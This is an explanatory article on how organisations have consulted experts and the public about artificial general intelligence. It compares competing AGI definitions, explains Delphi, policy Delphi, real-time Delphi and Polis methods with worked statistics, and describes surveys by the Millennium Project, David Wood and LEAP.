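# Public consultation on the societal impacts of artificial general intelligence through multi-stage surveys

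## What counts as AGI, and why ask people about it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people in most kinds of intellectual work. Since 2022, several organisations have asked specialists, officials, forecasters and members of the public what such systems would do to society and how to prepare for them. They have mostly asked in stages, using the answers to one questionnaire to shape the next or showing them to participants before they answer again. Each organiser chose its own definition of AGI, and the definitions differ enough that one person could reasonably expect AGI by 2030 under one and by 2050 under another.

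### Narrow, general and super

A common scheme sorts AI into narrow, general and super. Narrow AI serves a limited purpose. *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), by the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, gives cancer diagnosis and driving as examples. It also classes generative models that answer questions, write code and summarise reports as narrow AI. The Millennium Project's *Briefing Sheet on Governaning AGI June 2024* (2024) says that narrow AI is a tool, while AGI would act more like an agent.

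Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The Millennium Project's *GDC submission*, a paper for the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, adds to this definition that a superintelligence sets its own goals and acts outside human control, whereas humans still set the goals of an AGI.

Some researchers put the first boundary elsewhere. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argued with the computer scientist Peter Norvig in 2023 that the large language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. On this view, the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow.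 So in 2023 and 2024 the Millennium Project classed chatbots as narrow AI while Agüera y Arcas and Norvig classed the same ones as AGI, even though both sides could have agreed on what the chatbots could do.

### Three survey definitions

For its late 2023 consultation, The Millennium Project defined AGI as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously. The AI must address novel problems with novel, complex strategies similar to or better than those of humans. Given an objective, such a system could query data sources, phone people and rewrite its own code to gain an ability it lacked. The definition contains no numbers, and it does not specify which humans set the standard, how many kinds of problem a system must handle to be general, or how often it may fail.

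David Wood, co-chair of the Millennium Project's UK node, wanted a definition with as few required attributes as possible. He launched his own open survey in June 2023, which The Millennium Project's *Survey on key open questions about AGI* (2023) announced, and set out the definition in Transpolitica's *Key open questions about the transition to AGI*. He took the name apart word by word:

- *Artificial* means that the system, once started, runs without active human help, such as a person choosing answers on its behalf.
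- *Intelligence* means that it can predict future observations, work out which interventions would change an outcome, devise experiments where its knowledge is uncertain, and learn when events contradict its expectations.
- *General* means that it matches or surpasses humans at all of this, in every domain that interests them, from the arts to military affairs. Unaided, it must also be at least as good as humans at finding ways to improve itself.

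Wood's definition does not require an AGI to be conscious, to have "actual" understanding or to be able to choose its own goals. It lists few attributes, though "every domain" is a high bar. His first question asked respondents about the definition, and several wanted changes. Kristian Freed pointed out that it included the ability to devise experiments but not the ability to act, so the system would depend on humans for new data. A respondent named Calum proposed a much shorter definition, an AI with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human.

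The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has questioned the same panel repeatedly since June 2025, instead uses a numerical definition that does not mention learning, autonomy or self-modification. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. First, in every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile human professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Second, running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

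These definitions can disagree about the same system. A hypothetical company sells an AI that does the desk work of accountants, lawyers, programmers and every other office occupation. On 95% of their tasks, it outperforms 90% of professionals, at twice the cost of their labour. It learns nothing after release, cannot change its own code, and waits for a person to approve each step. This system is AGI by LEAP's definition but not by the Millennium Project's, because it lacks learning, self-editing and autonomy. Wood's definition also excludes it, because it relies on active human help and does not learn from its failed predictions.

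Now suppose the company removes the approval step and lets the system learn and rewrite itself, and the running cost rises to twenty times a human wage. The Millennium Project would count it as AGI, and so would Wood if its abilities extended beyond office work to every domain people care about. Its price alone would rule it out under LEAP's definition. This changed version is the one that matters for questions about runaway systems, where price is hardly relevant. But the frozen version could disrupt office jobs more, because employers could afford it.

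Researchers outside the surveys use other definitions. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) draws on the psychology of human ability and requires a system to match the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of definitions and concludes that the systems of 2024 and 2025 fail this one. Those systems did well on tasks that drew on knowledge but badly at basic functions such as storing long-term memories, and the definition requires them to match the adult across the full range of abilities.

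By December 2026, whether AGI had already arrived depended on the standard used. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both said that it had. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test. In November, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, using the term to mean a system as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. By contrast, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

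Epoch's tasks include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). This is ordinary desk work of the kind LEAP's definition covers, so LEAP's threshold still looks some way off. It is harder to judge whether the Millennium Project's threshold has been met, because part of what it offered in 2024 as an illustration of AGI is now a product feature. When Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to start a business, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments and prompted for permission to start sending them records requests.

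### Consultation, poll and forecast

An opinion poll measures what a population thinks. The pollster draws or weights the sample to resemble the population on known traits such as age, sex and education, and can then use the answers to estimate what everyone else thinks. The Center for the Governance of AI (2019), then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ran one in June 2018. The survey firm YouGov questioned a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults and found mixed feelings about developing AI. A legislator who wants to know how many voters hold a view needs a poll like this.

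An expert forecast has a different purpose, since events can prove it right or wrong. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, reasoning that governments must anticipate advances in AI to adapt policy to them. Forecasters need to be accurate, whether or not they resemble the population. LEAP therefore questions AI specialists and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions, and reports the general public's answers separately. In spring 2026 its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI as LEAP defines it exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

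A consultation collects views, reasons and proposals to inform a decision or a later stage of work, and its participants need not represent anyone else. In 2018 the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked technology experts, scholars, practitioners and other leaders about life with AI in 2030. One stated aim of Elon University's *Survey X* (2018) was to assess what interventions might emerge to deal with the problems. Wood headed a passage of his survey "*Not* an opinion poll", and did not want to measure the weight of public or even expert opinion. Participants were to revise their answers after reading each other's comments, and he promised to select comments for quality, whatever their number or length. In such an exercise, one respondent who notices a flaw that everyone else missed can be more useful than many who agree.

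In practice, these types overlap. Wood also asked respondents, who were self-selected, to forecast the date by which AGI would be 50% likely. The 2018 poll included forecasts too, and the Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* discusses whether differing definitions could explain why respondents' timelines differed from those in other surveys. The Center's researchers doubted that they did, partly because an earlier pilot with another definition had given similar results.

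An early open survey by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, shows that a large number of answers settles little. The physicist Max Tegmark launched it in August 2017 to accompany his book *Life 3.0*. Tegmark (2017) published the answers of the first 14,866 people in *Superintelligence survey*. He asked when AI would outperform humans at all intellectual tasks and whether that would be good, whether respondents wanted superintelligence at all, and who should control it. He also asked questions further from policy: whether an AI helper should be conscious, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and which of twelve imagined futures people preferred.

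That is more than seven times as many respondents as in the 2018 poll. But anyone could take part, and people who find a questionnaire attached to a book about superintelligence are unlikely to be typical, so their answers cannot be taken to represent the public's. The survey could still collect hopes and objections that a panel of researchers would have missed, and it did so five years before the staged consultations on AGI began.

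### Why ask so many people?

Tegmark's own reason was fairness. He wrote that a future that benefits as many people as possible has to include as many voices as possible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point by arguing from risk. In a short comment on the title page of The Millennium Project's 2024 report, he wrote that building AGI before solving the problem of governing it would be a fatal mistake for civilisation, and that "No entity has the right to make that mistake." If he is right, the people who would bear the consequences have a claim to be heard even if they know nothing about AI.

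Another reason to consult widely is that different people know different things. The Millennium Project began with 55 leading AGI experts and then recruited a much broader panel, because governance that people trust would also need politicians, international lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists. An engineer may know how a model could escape its controls but not how states evade treaty inspections. Neil, one of Wood's respondents, said that the few researchers who build a system will miss some dangers that only a much larger community of users will find.

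Dispersed knowledge is a reason to invite people such as economists and diplomats, but only the claim of the affected is a reason to invite everybody. The Millennium Project's *“The Rise and Implications of AGI” online survey* (2022) sought the "broadest possible global community", then listed AI specialists, business leaders, policy makers, advisers, analysts, educators, technologists, economists, futurists and social activists. Call-centre workers could have answered, but the invitation does not seem to have been aimed at them.

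Time is also a concern, because treaties, licensing systems and welfare programmes take years to build. University of Turku's *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* reports the Millennium Project's warning that there is little time to develop effective governance. Some of the proposals it describes would limit research to gain time for designing safeguards. LEAP's forecasts give the warning some support but are not conclusive. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

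One objection to consulting the public, raised by some of Wood's own participants, is that people cannot judge something they have never encountered. Brian Hunter was unsure how anyone could put a percentage on a risk "as yet intangible". Another respondent expected AGI to be very unlike human intelligence, in ways that people now find hard to conceive. The objection seems largely right when the public is asked for probabilities, but it also applies to specialists, who have not encountered AGI either and whose forecasts are correspondingly varied.

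Tegmark answered that surveys should ask what people want to happen, rather than passively asking what will happen as if the future were fixed. A patient can say whether she would accept a diagnosis that no doctor has checked without having a view on when AGI will arrive. This reply is weaker for the larger questions, because whether people want superintelligence depends on what they think it would do. Vid, another participant in Transpolitica's survey, noted that "AGI" makes some people think of Skynet, the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films, and others of very good chatbots. Two such people may both answer "no" but be rejecting different things. A shared definition helps, as does letting participants read each other's reasons. The objection has also weakened somewhat for AGI since 2017, because anyone can now try systems that some researchers place at or near the threshold, but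 it remains about as strong for superintelligence.

Dirk Bruere, who also answered Wood's survey, went further and thought that people could only react to the effects of AGI, not plan for them. If he is right, there is less to gain from asking early. But reacting quickly also takes preparation. An unemployment scheme that can handle millions of new claims in a year has to exist before the claims arrive, and somebody has to decide beforehand who would qualify.

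## How does a survey in several stages work?

The stages of a survey can be rounds, phases or waves. In rounds, people answer the same questions again after seeing how others answered. In phases, the organisers base new questions on the results of the previous stage, and often put them to different people. In waves, they survey the same panel repeatedly over time, as LEAP's organisers do.

The same result can mean different things depending on whether the stages are rounds, waves or phases. Suppose that 40% of respondents favour licensing AI developers in the first stage and 60% do in the second. If the stages were rounds a few weeks apart, seeing other people's answers probably swayed some respondents. If they were waves six months apart, a news story, a new product or opponents leaving the panel could also explain the rise. If they were phases with different respondents, perhaps nobody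 changed their mind and the second group favoured licensing more from the start.

Stages are mainly useful for developing ideas, because proposals must be made before anyone can rate them. According to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the project's experts first answered 22 questions, and its broader panel then assessed 40 potential regulations and guidelines.

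### The classic Delphi survey

Surveys in rounds mostly descend from the Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) dates its main innovation, repeated questioning with controlled feedback, to 1953. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) presents Delphi as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts.

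A Delphi survey is designed to avoid the faults of meetings. In a meeting, the people who talk most have the most influence, even though how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. Much of the conversation serves the interests of individuals or of the group and does little to solve the problem. People also feel pressure to agree. In a Delphi survey, participants answer anonymously, and the organisers control what they see of each other's answers. The group's result is a statistic, usually the median, that nobody has to agree with.

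Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, describe the full procedure:

1. Panellists say in their own words which issues matter. The organisers merge the replies into a questionnaire.
2. Each panellist answers it privately, usually with numbers such as dates or percentages.
3. The organisers calculate the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and send them to everyone.
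4. Panellists whose answers lie outside the middle half may have to give reasons, which the others read without knowing who wrote them.
5. Everyone answers again. The organisers repeat the process until the answers stop changing much, and take the median of the last round as the group's judgement.

Rowe and Wright think three rounds with a fixed questionnaire are generally enough. Helmer-Hirschberg used four questionnaires in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967). Many organisers write the questions themselves and never collect panellists' reasons for their answers. This saves work, but panellists may have to answer questions they consider unbalanced, and they learn that others disagree without learning why.

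The rule about reasons is also lopsided because it applies only to outliers, who must justify their answers in writing and can avoid doing so again by moving closer to the median. A panellist already near the median never has to defend her answer, even if she guessed. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone for reasons, because people can reach similar numbers in different ways.

### Eight panellists answer twice

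Suppose eight panellists estimate the probability, in per cent, that unemployment in their country will exceed 15% in 2040. The table gives their first answers and two possible sets of second answers.

| Panellist | First answer | Second answer if people drift inwards | Second answer if H's argument persuades people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 30 | 50 |
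| D | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| E | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| F | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| G | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| H | 90 | 70 | 90 |
| **Median** | 35 | 35 | 55 |
| **Quartiles** | 15 and 60 | 25 and 45 | 45 and 65 |
| **Interquartile range** | 45 | 20 | 20 |

When eight answers are sorted from lowest to highest, the median is halfway between the fourth and the fifth. The lower quartile is the median of the four lowest answers, and the upper quartile is the median of the four highest. The interquartile range is the distance between the quartiles.

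When people drift inwards, nobody crosses the original median of 35, so the panel's best guess stays there. But the interquartile range falls from 45 points to 20, and a reader could easily think the experts now know more. When H's argument persuades people, B, C and D cross the original median and raise it to 55. The range is again 20, so someone who saw only the range could not tell the two cases apart.

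Crossing the median does not prove that a panellist learned something, since H's argument could be persuasive and wrong. Moving towards the median can still be sensible. Dalkey pointed out that when the panel's answers to a factual question span the true figure, the median is generally closer to that figure than more than half of the individual answers are. A panellist who knows little will therefore probably improve her own answer by moving towards the median, but she adds no information to the group's answer.

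A researcher needs questions with known answers to separate learning from conformity. In 1968 Dalkey's team asked students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students did not know the answers but could make informed guesses. Dalkey found that their second answers were affected by what he called the pull of the median and the pull of the true, and that the pull of the median was much stronger.

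Students who kept their first answers tended to have been more accurate than those who changed them. This explains part of the improvement between rounds, because when the less accurate people move towards the group's average, the average moves towards the more accurate people who kept their answers. Dalkey suspected that feedback also brought out information that the students had not used the first time.

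In Dalkey's results, groups that agreed more closely in the first round were more accurate on average. After feedback, the same degree of agreement went with a larger error. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged more than their gain in accuracy justified. Agreement before feedback is therefore better evidence of accuracy than agreement after it, and a Delphi report that gives only final figures omits the more informative first-round spread.

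### Does feedback make answers more accurate?

In Dalkey's experiments, the group median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and stayed the same on 80. In each of the eleven groups, it improved at least as often as it worsened, but the gains were small.

People's answers might improve in a second round just because they have thought about the question again. To test this, some researchers have used control groups that answered again without seeing anyone else's answers. According to Rowe and Wright, these comparisons suggest that feedback is unnecessary or even harmful. They blame the type of feedback, which was usually just a mean or median. In an earlier experiment, they showed one group only averages, another only reasons, and a third nothing. The forecasts of the group that saw reasons improved most. Its members changed their answers less often than the others,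 but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth.

Dalkey had also tested whether sharing reasons helped, using a control group, and found no benefit. His participants were students guessing at almanac figures, so they may have had few reasons worth reading. A 1971 experiment by Jolson and Rossow, which Rowe and Wright cite, fits this explanation. It used separate panels of computing staff and naval personnel. Between rounds, the panels became more accurate on questions from their own fields and less accurate on questions from outside them.

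Rowe and Wright also counted studies that compared Delphi with simpler methods. Twelve studies favoured Delphi over the average of a single round, two favoured the average and two found no substantial difference. This evidence is weaker than the count suggests, because only five of the twelve reported a significant gain in accuracy, and two of those five may have analysed the same data. Five studies favoured Delphi over ordinary group discussion, one favoured discussion and a couple were ties.

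Two of Dalkey's experiments help to explain why discussion does no better. In one, two groups of five graduate students each answered ten questions by discussion and ten by anonymous questionnaire. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer 13 times and discussion 7 times, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other, 23 people answered twenty questions, saw the medians and quartiles, and answered again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time. Seeing the figures improved eight medians and worsened four. Discussion improved nine and worsened eight, so it changed many medians with little net gain.

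Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, ran a larger comparison, randomly assigning 227 students to 44 small groups, eleven for each of the four methods. All the groups estimated the same ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000. In the nominal groups, people gave estimates alone, discussed them and then gave final estimates alone. In the prediction markets, they traded contracts whose value depended on the right answer.

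| Method | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 |
| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 |

The differences between the four methods were not statistically significant, but only Delphi significantly beat the average of its own members' first estimates. Graefe and Armstrong acknowledge that the setting favored meetings, because the students had no bosses in the room. The participants preferred methods that let them talk to each other, although the Delphi groups had the most confidence in their results.

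In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974), a researcher at RAND, where Delphi was developed, called the conventional version unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He wanted more rigorous questionnaires to replace it, except perhaps as an informal way to stimulate ideas. Later experiments have had more favorable results, but they support only the claim that a Delphi panel usually does a little better than a single round on questions with checkable answers.

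The case for several rounds is weaker for long-range forecasts, which many AGI surveys ask for. Rowe and Wright cite a study by Brockhoff in which Delphi did better than meetings on almanac questions but worse on forecasts, though the forecasts may have been harder. They also cite a study by Parenté and colleagues in which a second round improved predictions of when an event would happen but not of whether it would happen. If that result holds for AGI, more rounds may help a panel predict when AGI will arrive but not whether it will cause mass unemployment.

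### Policy Delphi

Many questions about AGI have no correct answer, so feedback can't bring a panel closer to one. Whether governments should license AGI developers, for example, depends partly on what people value. Murray Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 for questions like this. In Linstone and Turoff's *The Delphi Method* (1975), he writes that policy issues have no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". The organisers therefore look for the strongest opposing views and give a decision-maker the options with the evidence for each.

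Turoff's procedure has six steps. The organisers formulate the issue, collect options, and find out where participants already agree and where they differ. They then ask those who disagree for their reasons, and have the whole group evaluate those reasons and reconsider the options. In theory this takes five rounds, but most organisers need only three or four because they draft the obvious issues and options themselves beforehand.

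Participants rate each option separately for desirability and feasibility. An option that many people find desirable but unfeasible starts a discussion about what stands in the way. Participants also rate how important each supporting argument is and how confident they are that it is true. The scales have no neutral point, but anyone may answer "no judgment". Turoff wanted to make people think until they could take a side, and he reports that this upset some people who thought a Delphi should aim only for consensus.

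Organisers can use a measure by Jerry Schneider to find the items that divide the panel. They calculate the average rating in each subgroup, take the difference between every pair of subgroups, and add up the differences. Suppose that engineers, diplomats and trade unionists give an option average ratings of 1.5, 2 and 3.5. The differences are 0.5, 1.5 and 2, so the score is 4. An option with averages of 2, 2 and 2.5 scores 1. The organisers can then focus the next round on the first option.

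A policy Delphi depends heavily on its organisers. They may add their own comments when the panel neglects part of a subject, and Turoff admits that only their integrity prevents them from steering the result. He suggests having at least two organisers so that they can check each other. He meant the results to inform a committee, which would still make the policy.

### Real-time Delphi

Rounds are slow because the organisers must wait for the last questionnaire, summarise the answers and send everything out again, and meanwhile participants lose interest. In *Delphi Process*, Brown (1968) expected that experts would soon sit at consoles while a computer worked out the group's response and fed it back. By 1975 Linstone and Turoff were calling computer-run versions "real-time Delphi". Gordon and Pease later presented a version with no rounds in *RT Delphi*.

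Participants fill in an online questionnaire, and the software updates the group's results as answers arrive. The Millennium Project, which has used the method for years, encourages people to come back as often as they like. On each visit, they see their own answers beside the group's current ones and can revise or justify their own.

In *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023) compared survey formats by randomly assigning 222 parents, health professionals and researchers to a three-round survey or a real-time one. Both groups rated the same outcomes from 1 to 9 to help decide which ones should be measured in trials of treatments for neonatal encephalopathy, a brain condition in newborn babies. In the real-time version, participants saw everyone else's ratings immediately after giving their own, and could then change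 them.

In the real-time group, 83% of people finished the survey, compared with 54% in the three-round group. Including recruitment, the real-time survey took 14 weeks and the three-round survey took 20. Most people in the real-time group never changed a rating, and Quirke and colleagues concluded that making people go through three rounds added little. But the two surveys gave different priority to 26 of the 92 outcomes, and the trial cannot show which list was better because nobody knows the right one.

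The high drop-out rate also makes convergence harder to interpret. If those who disagree most with the majority leave, the spread of answers will narrow from round to round even if nobody changes their mind. Comparing the first and last answers of only those who finished avoids this problem, but it omits the dissenters who dropped out.

Real-time surveys have a different weakness because the first people to answer provide the feedback for everyone else. Quirke and colleagues collected answers from 17 participants, including members of every stakeholder group, before opening the survey more widely. Even so, among people who changed their ratings, later recruits tended to end up closer to the group's average than earlier ones. If participants can see the results before answering, the organisers also have no independent first answer and cannot tell how much the group influenced participants'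 answers.

### Statement voting

In statement voting, participants write most of the statements, whereas Delphi organisers write or at least edit the questions. The best-known tool is Polis, an open-source web application that Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues describe in detail in *Polis* (2021). The organisers post an open prompt and perhaps a few initial statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and they can add statements for others to vote on. They cannot reply to each other, which makes it harder to take the conversation off topic.

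The software puts the votes in a table with one row for each participant and one column for each statement. It records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on every statement, so the software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times.

When participants vote on 100 statements, each participant has 100 numbers, too many to plot. The software uses principal component analysis to reduce them to two, which set the participant's position on a map, so people who voted alike appear close together. The first axis is the combination of statements on which participants differ most. The second is the combination, independent of the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible.

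Filling in missing votes with averages makes people who voted on few statements look more moderate than they may be. To correct this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by the square root of the total number of statements divided by the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues call their approach to missing votes somewhat ad hoc.

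Next, the software uses K-means clustering to find groups on the map. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns every participant to the nearest one, moves each point to the average position of its participants, and repeats until the points barely move. The software tries two, three, four and five groups and picks the number that gives the most compact and distinct groups. It never tries a single group, so a report that participants "fell into two groups" does not by itself show that they were divided.

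In a 2015 consultation on Uber in Taiwan, participants split into supporters and opponents of the company. The analysis covered 1,238 participants and the 98 statements that remained after the organisers had removed unclear, irrelevant and duplicate ones. The map's first axis captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second 6.2%. Because the map left out more than 70% of the variation, two people who appeared side by side could still disagree about a lot. Both groups agreed that drivers should have liability insurance.

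Polis finds such common ground with a score that *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) calls group-informed consensus. For each group, the software adds one to the number of people who agreed with a statement and divides by the number who voted on it plus two, counting passes as votes. It then multiplies the results for all the groups:

score = product over groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

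The added numbers stop a few votes from counting for too much. If only one person in a group has voted, and that person agreed, the group's figure is 2/3 rather than 1. If nobody has voted, the figure is 1/2.

If 40 of 50 voters in one group and 6 of 10 in another agree with a statement, its score is 41/52 × 7/12, or about 0.46, and its overall support is 77%. A statement with which 36 of the 50 and 8 of the 10 agree has less overall support, at 73%, but a higher score of 37/52 × 9/12, or about 0.53. Polis ranks the second statement higher because the small group counts as much as the large one. This protects minorities from being outvoted, but it also makes the ranking depend on how the software divided voters into groups.

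Scores are comparable only within one consultation. A statement with a figure of 0.8 in every group scores 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five. A government also can't tell from a high score what to do first, since participants say whether they agree but not how much they care. Polis has no second round, so people who vote early see statements added later only if they return.

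## Which multi-stage consultations on AGI have been held, and who answered?

Organisers have run at least five multi-stage exercises relevant to AGI since 2022. Three came from a circle of futurists around the Millennium Project. David Wood helped to run the first, ran the second himself and wrote part of the third, so the three are not independent measures of informed opinion. The other two are LEAP and a vote among people connected with an AI ethics conference. Specialists and people already interested in AI gave most of the answers in every exercise except LEAP. Only LEAP's organisers tried to include a cross-section of the public, and only in the United States.

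### "The Rise and Implications of AGI", 2022

Fast Future, a foresight firm, ran the earliest survey with London Futurists, a discussion group that Wood chairs, and the Millennium Project's UK node. The Millennium Project announced it on 30 January 2022, leaving respondents about three weeks to reply. Each main question had multiple-choice answers and a text box for comments, and the organisers expected the form to take 10 to 30 minutes. They described the survey as part of a longer process in which they would return each phase's results to the community to prompt further discussion.

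The announcement addressed a long list of professions around the world, but London Futurists' *The Rise and Implications of AGI* (2022), an invitation to a webinar on the results, describes the people invited as the organisers' own contacts. The organisers received 199 responses from 42 countries on six continents. That is fewer than five per country on average, too few to compare countries. The responses may also be less varied than this spread suggests, because people who follow London Futurists have probably heard much the same arguments about AGI wherever they live.

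The organisers gave their feedback in webinars. On 24 March they held two 45-minute sessions on how AGI might emerge, and a week later two more on its implications. On 2 April, Wood and Rohit Talwar of Fast Future went through the main points of agreement and disagreement. Anyone could attend, ask questions and vote on which to answer first. Unlike in a Delphi survey, the audience could include people who had never filled in the form, and nobody had to reconsider an answer.

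In mid-September the organisers reopened the survey for just over a week to record any changes in people's thinking, because so much had happened in the field in the previous few months. The reopened survey could have served as a second wave, but only if the organisers knew who had answered both times. It closed about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it would have been a useful record of what people interested in the field thought just before chatbots became familiar.

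No written report of the results from either period appears to be publicly available. The closest substitute is a video of the April webinar, London Futurists' *The Rise and Implications of AGI*, in which Talwar and Wood discuss some of the findings. Very little of what the survey's 199 respondents thought can therefore be compared with later answers, so the survey is useful mainly as the start of a series.

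### David Wood's surveys, 2023

Wood's first survey of his own, in June 2023, had a more elaborate procedure, which he described on the Transpolitica website. He published the questions for criticism, then a few days later added a form and invited everyone who believed they had good insights to fill it in. About half the questions had fixed answers, the rest were open, and respondents could skip any of them. Every few weeks he copied selected comments onto the survey page, naming the writers who agreed to be named. He could then add or remove questions, and earlier respondents could revise their answers. He planned to continue until further rounds added little new.

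Wood called this a Delphi survey, but he gave participants each other's arguments without a median or any other summary figure. This has some merit, since reasons helped more than averages in Rowe and Wright's experiment, and participants weren't shown a majority view that they might drift towards. But they saw only the arguments that Wood thought would improve the public conversation, and he had also written the questions. Turoff recommended a second organiser for this situation.

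The second survey, Transpolitica's *Anticipating AI-30* (2023), opened on 1 September. Wood dropped the term AGI "to sidestep fruitless debates over terminology" and asked about "AI-30", the AI systems of 2030. He asked participants to assume that these systems would extend and combine those of 2023. They could make predictions, devise experiments and learn from their mistakes, and would be better at surveillance and deception, but might still hallucinate or fail in other ways. Participants did not have to assume that AI-30 would be fully general or would outperform humans at every mental task.

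Replacing AGI with "AI in 2030" made the governance questions easier to answer for respondents who think AGI is impossible, since even they must accept that some kind of AI will exist in 2030. But it also meant that the two surveys covered different things. Someone who expects modest systems in 2030 and AGI in 2060 might want light rules for the first and strict rules for the second, so her answers to the two surveys could differ even if she had not changed her mind.

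Wood called the second survey "round 2", but it had new questions, so it was a phase in the sense used here. For the first survey, he had said participants could update their answers, but for the second he mentioned only updating their understanding. Some people took part in both surveys. Tim Pendry, Jenina Bas, Tony Czarnecki and Neil all have comments on both survey pages.

Some of the fixed answers were awkward. One question concerned emergence, the appearance of abilities in large AI systems that nobody designed into them. Among the fixed answers, respondents could call the idea over-hyped only by also agreeing that it did not deserve further study. Bas commented that emergence was over-hyped but that people should keep it in view. Counting only the ticked answers would have missed her position, unless she had chosen "something else".

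For the first survey, Wood drew on interim findings from the Millennium Project's larger study, and he planned to contribute the survey's results to that study. He promised to make the second survey's conclusions available to participants in the AI Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023.

### The Millennium Project's three phases, 2023 to 2026

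The Millennium Project's study is the most ambitious of the five in scope. Its steering committee first reviewed articles, conference proceedings and online material, then wrote 22 questions and chose 55 experts and "thought leaders" from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, Canada, the European Union and Russia. *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) reports the results of this first phase. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark helped found, and the Dubai Future Foundation paid for the work.

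Slides for The Millennium Project's *27th Anniversary Planning Committee Meeting* (2023) name most of the 55 experts. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, as well as Elon Musk, Bill Gates, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a science fiction writer and a doctoral student. Six people are anonymous: three from Chinese institutions, two from Russian ones and one retired from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn are listed as affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, one of the study's funders.

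According to the slides, the team interviewed only about 25 of these people about the 22 questions and "documented" another 30. Some experts sent written answers, and for others the team collected statements already online. The slides list YouTube and OpenAI's blog as the sources for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Using existing statements let the team include famous people who would probably have declined an interview. But anyone who quotes an old blog post under a new question has to decide what its writer would have been answering, and the writer cannot reject the question or add a qualification. When The Millennium Project (2026) announced the complete study, it described the first phase as interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers, which overstates the number of interviews.

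Respondents chose which questions to answer, so coverage was uneven. Responses to the first question, about how today's AI might develop into AGI, fill about eight pages of the report, while those to the fourteenth, about who was doing the best work on governing AGI, fill less than one. The questions fall under four headings: the origin of AGI, values, governance and control. They range from whether AGIs should have rights to how quantum computing would affect control over them. None is directly about jobs, incomes or public services, although experts could have raised these subjects when asked about the worst outcomes of bad governance. This omission matters because the later phases built on the answers.

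For the second phase, the team turned the experts' views into proposals for a wider panel to judge in a real-time Delphi. One of the 55 experts was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. According to the slides, he proposed putting all the most powerful AI chips into a limited number of internationally supervised computing centres, with equal access for every country that signed a treaty. The team asked Delphi participants how effective such a system would be. Participants also judged a decentralised model in which nobody owns AGI. The question gave the example of SingularityNET, a network run by Ben Goertzel, another of the 55.

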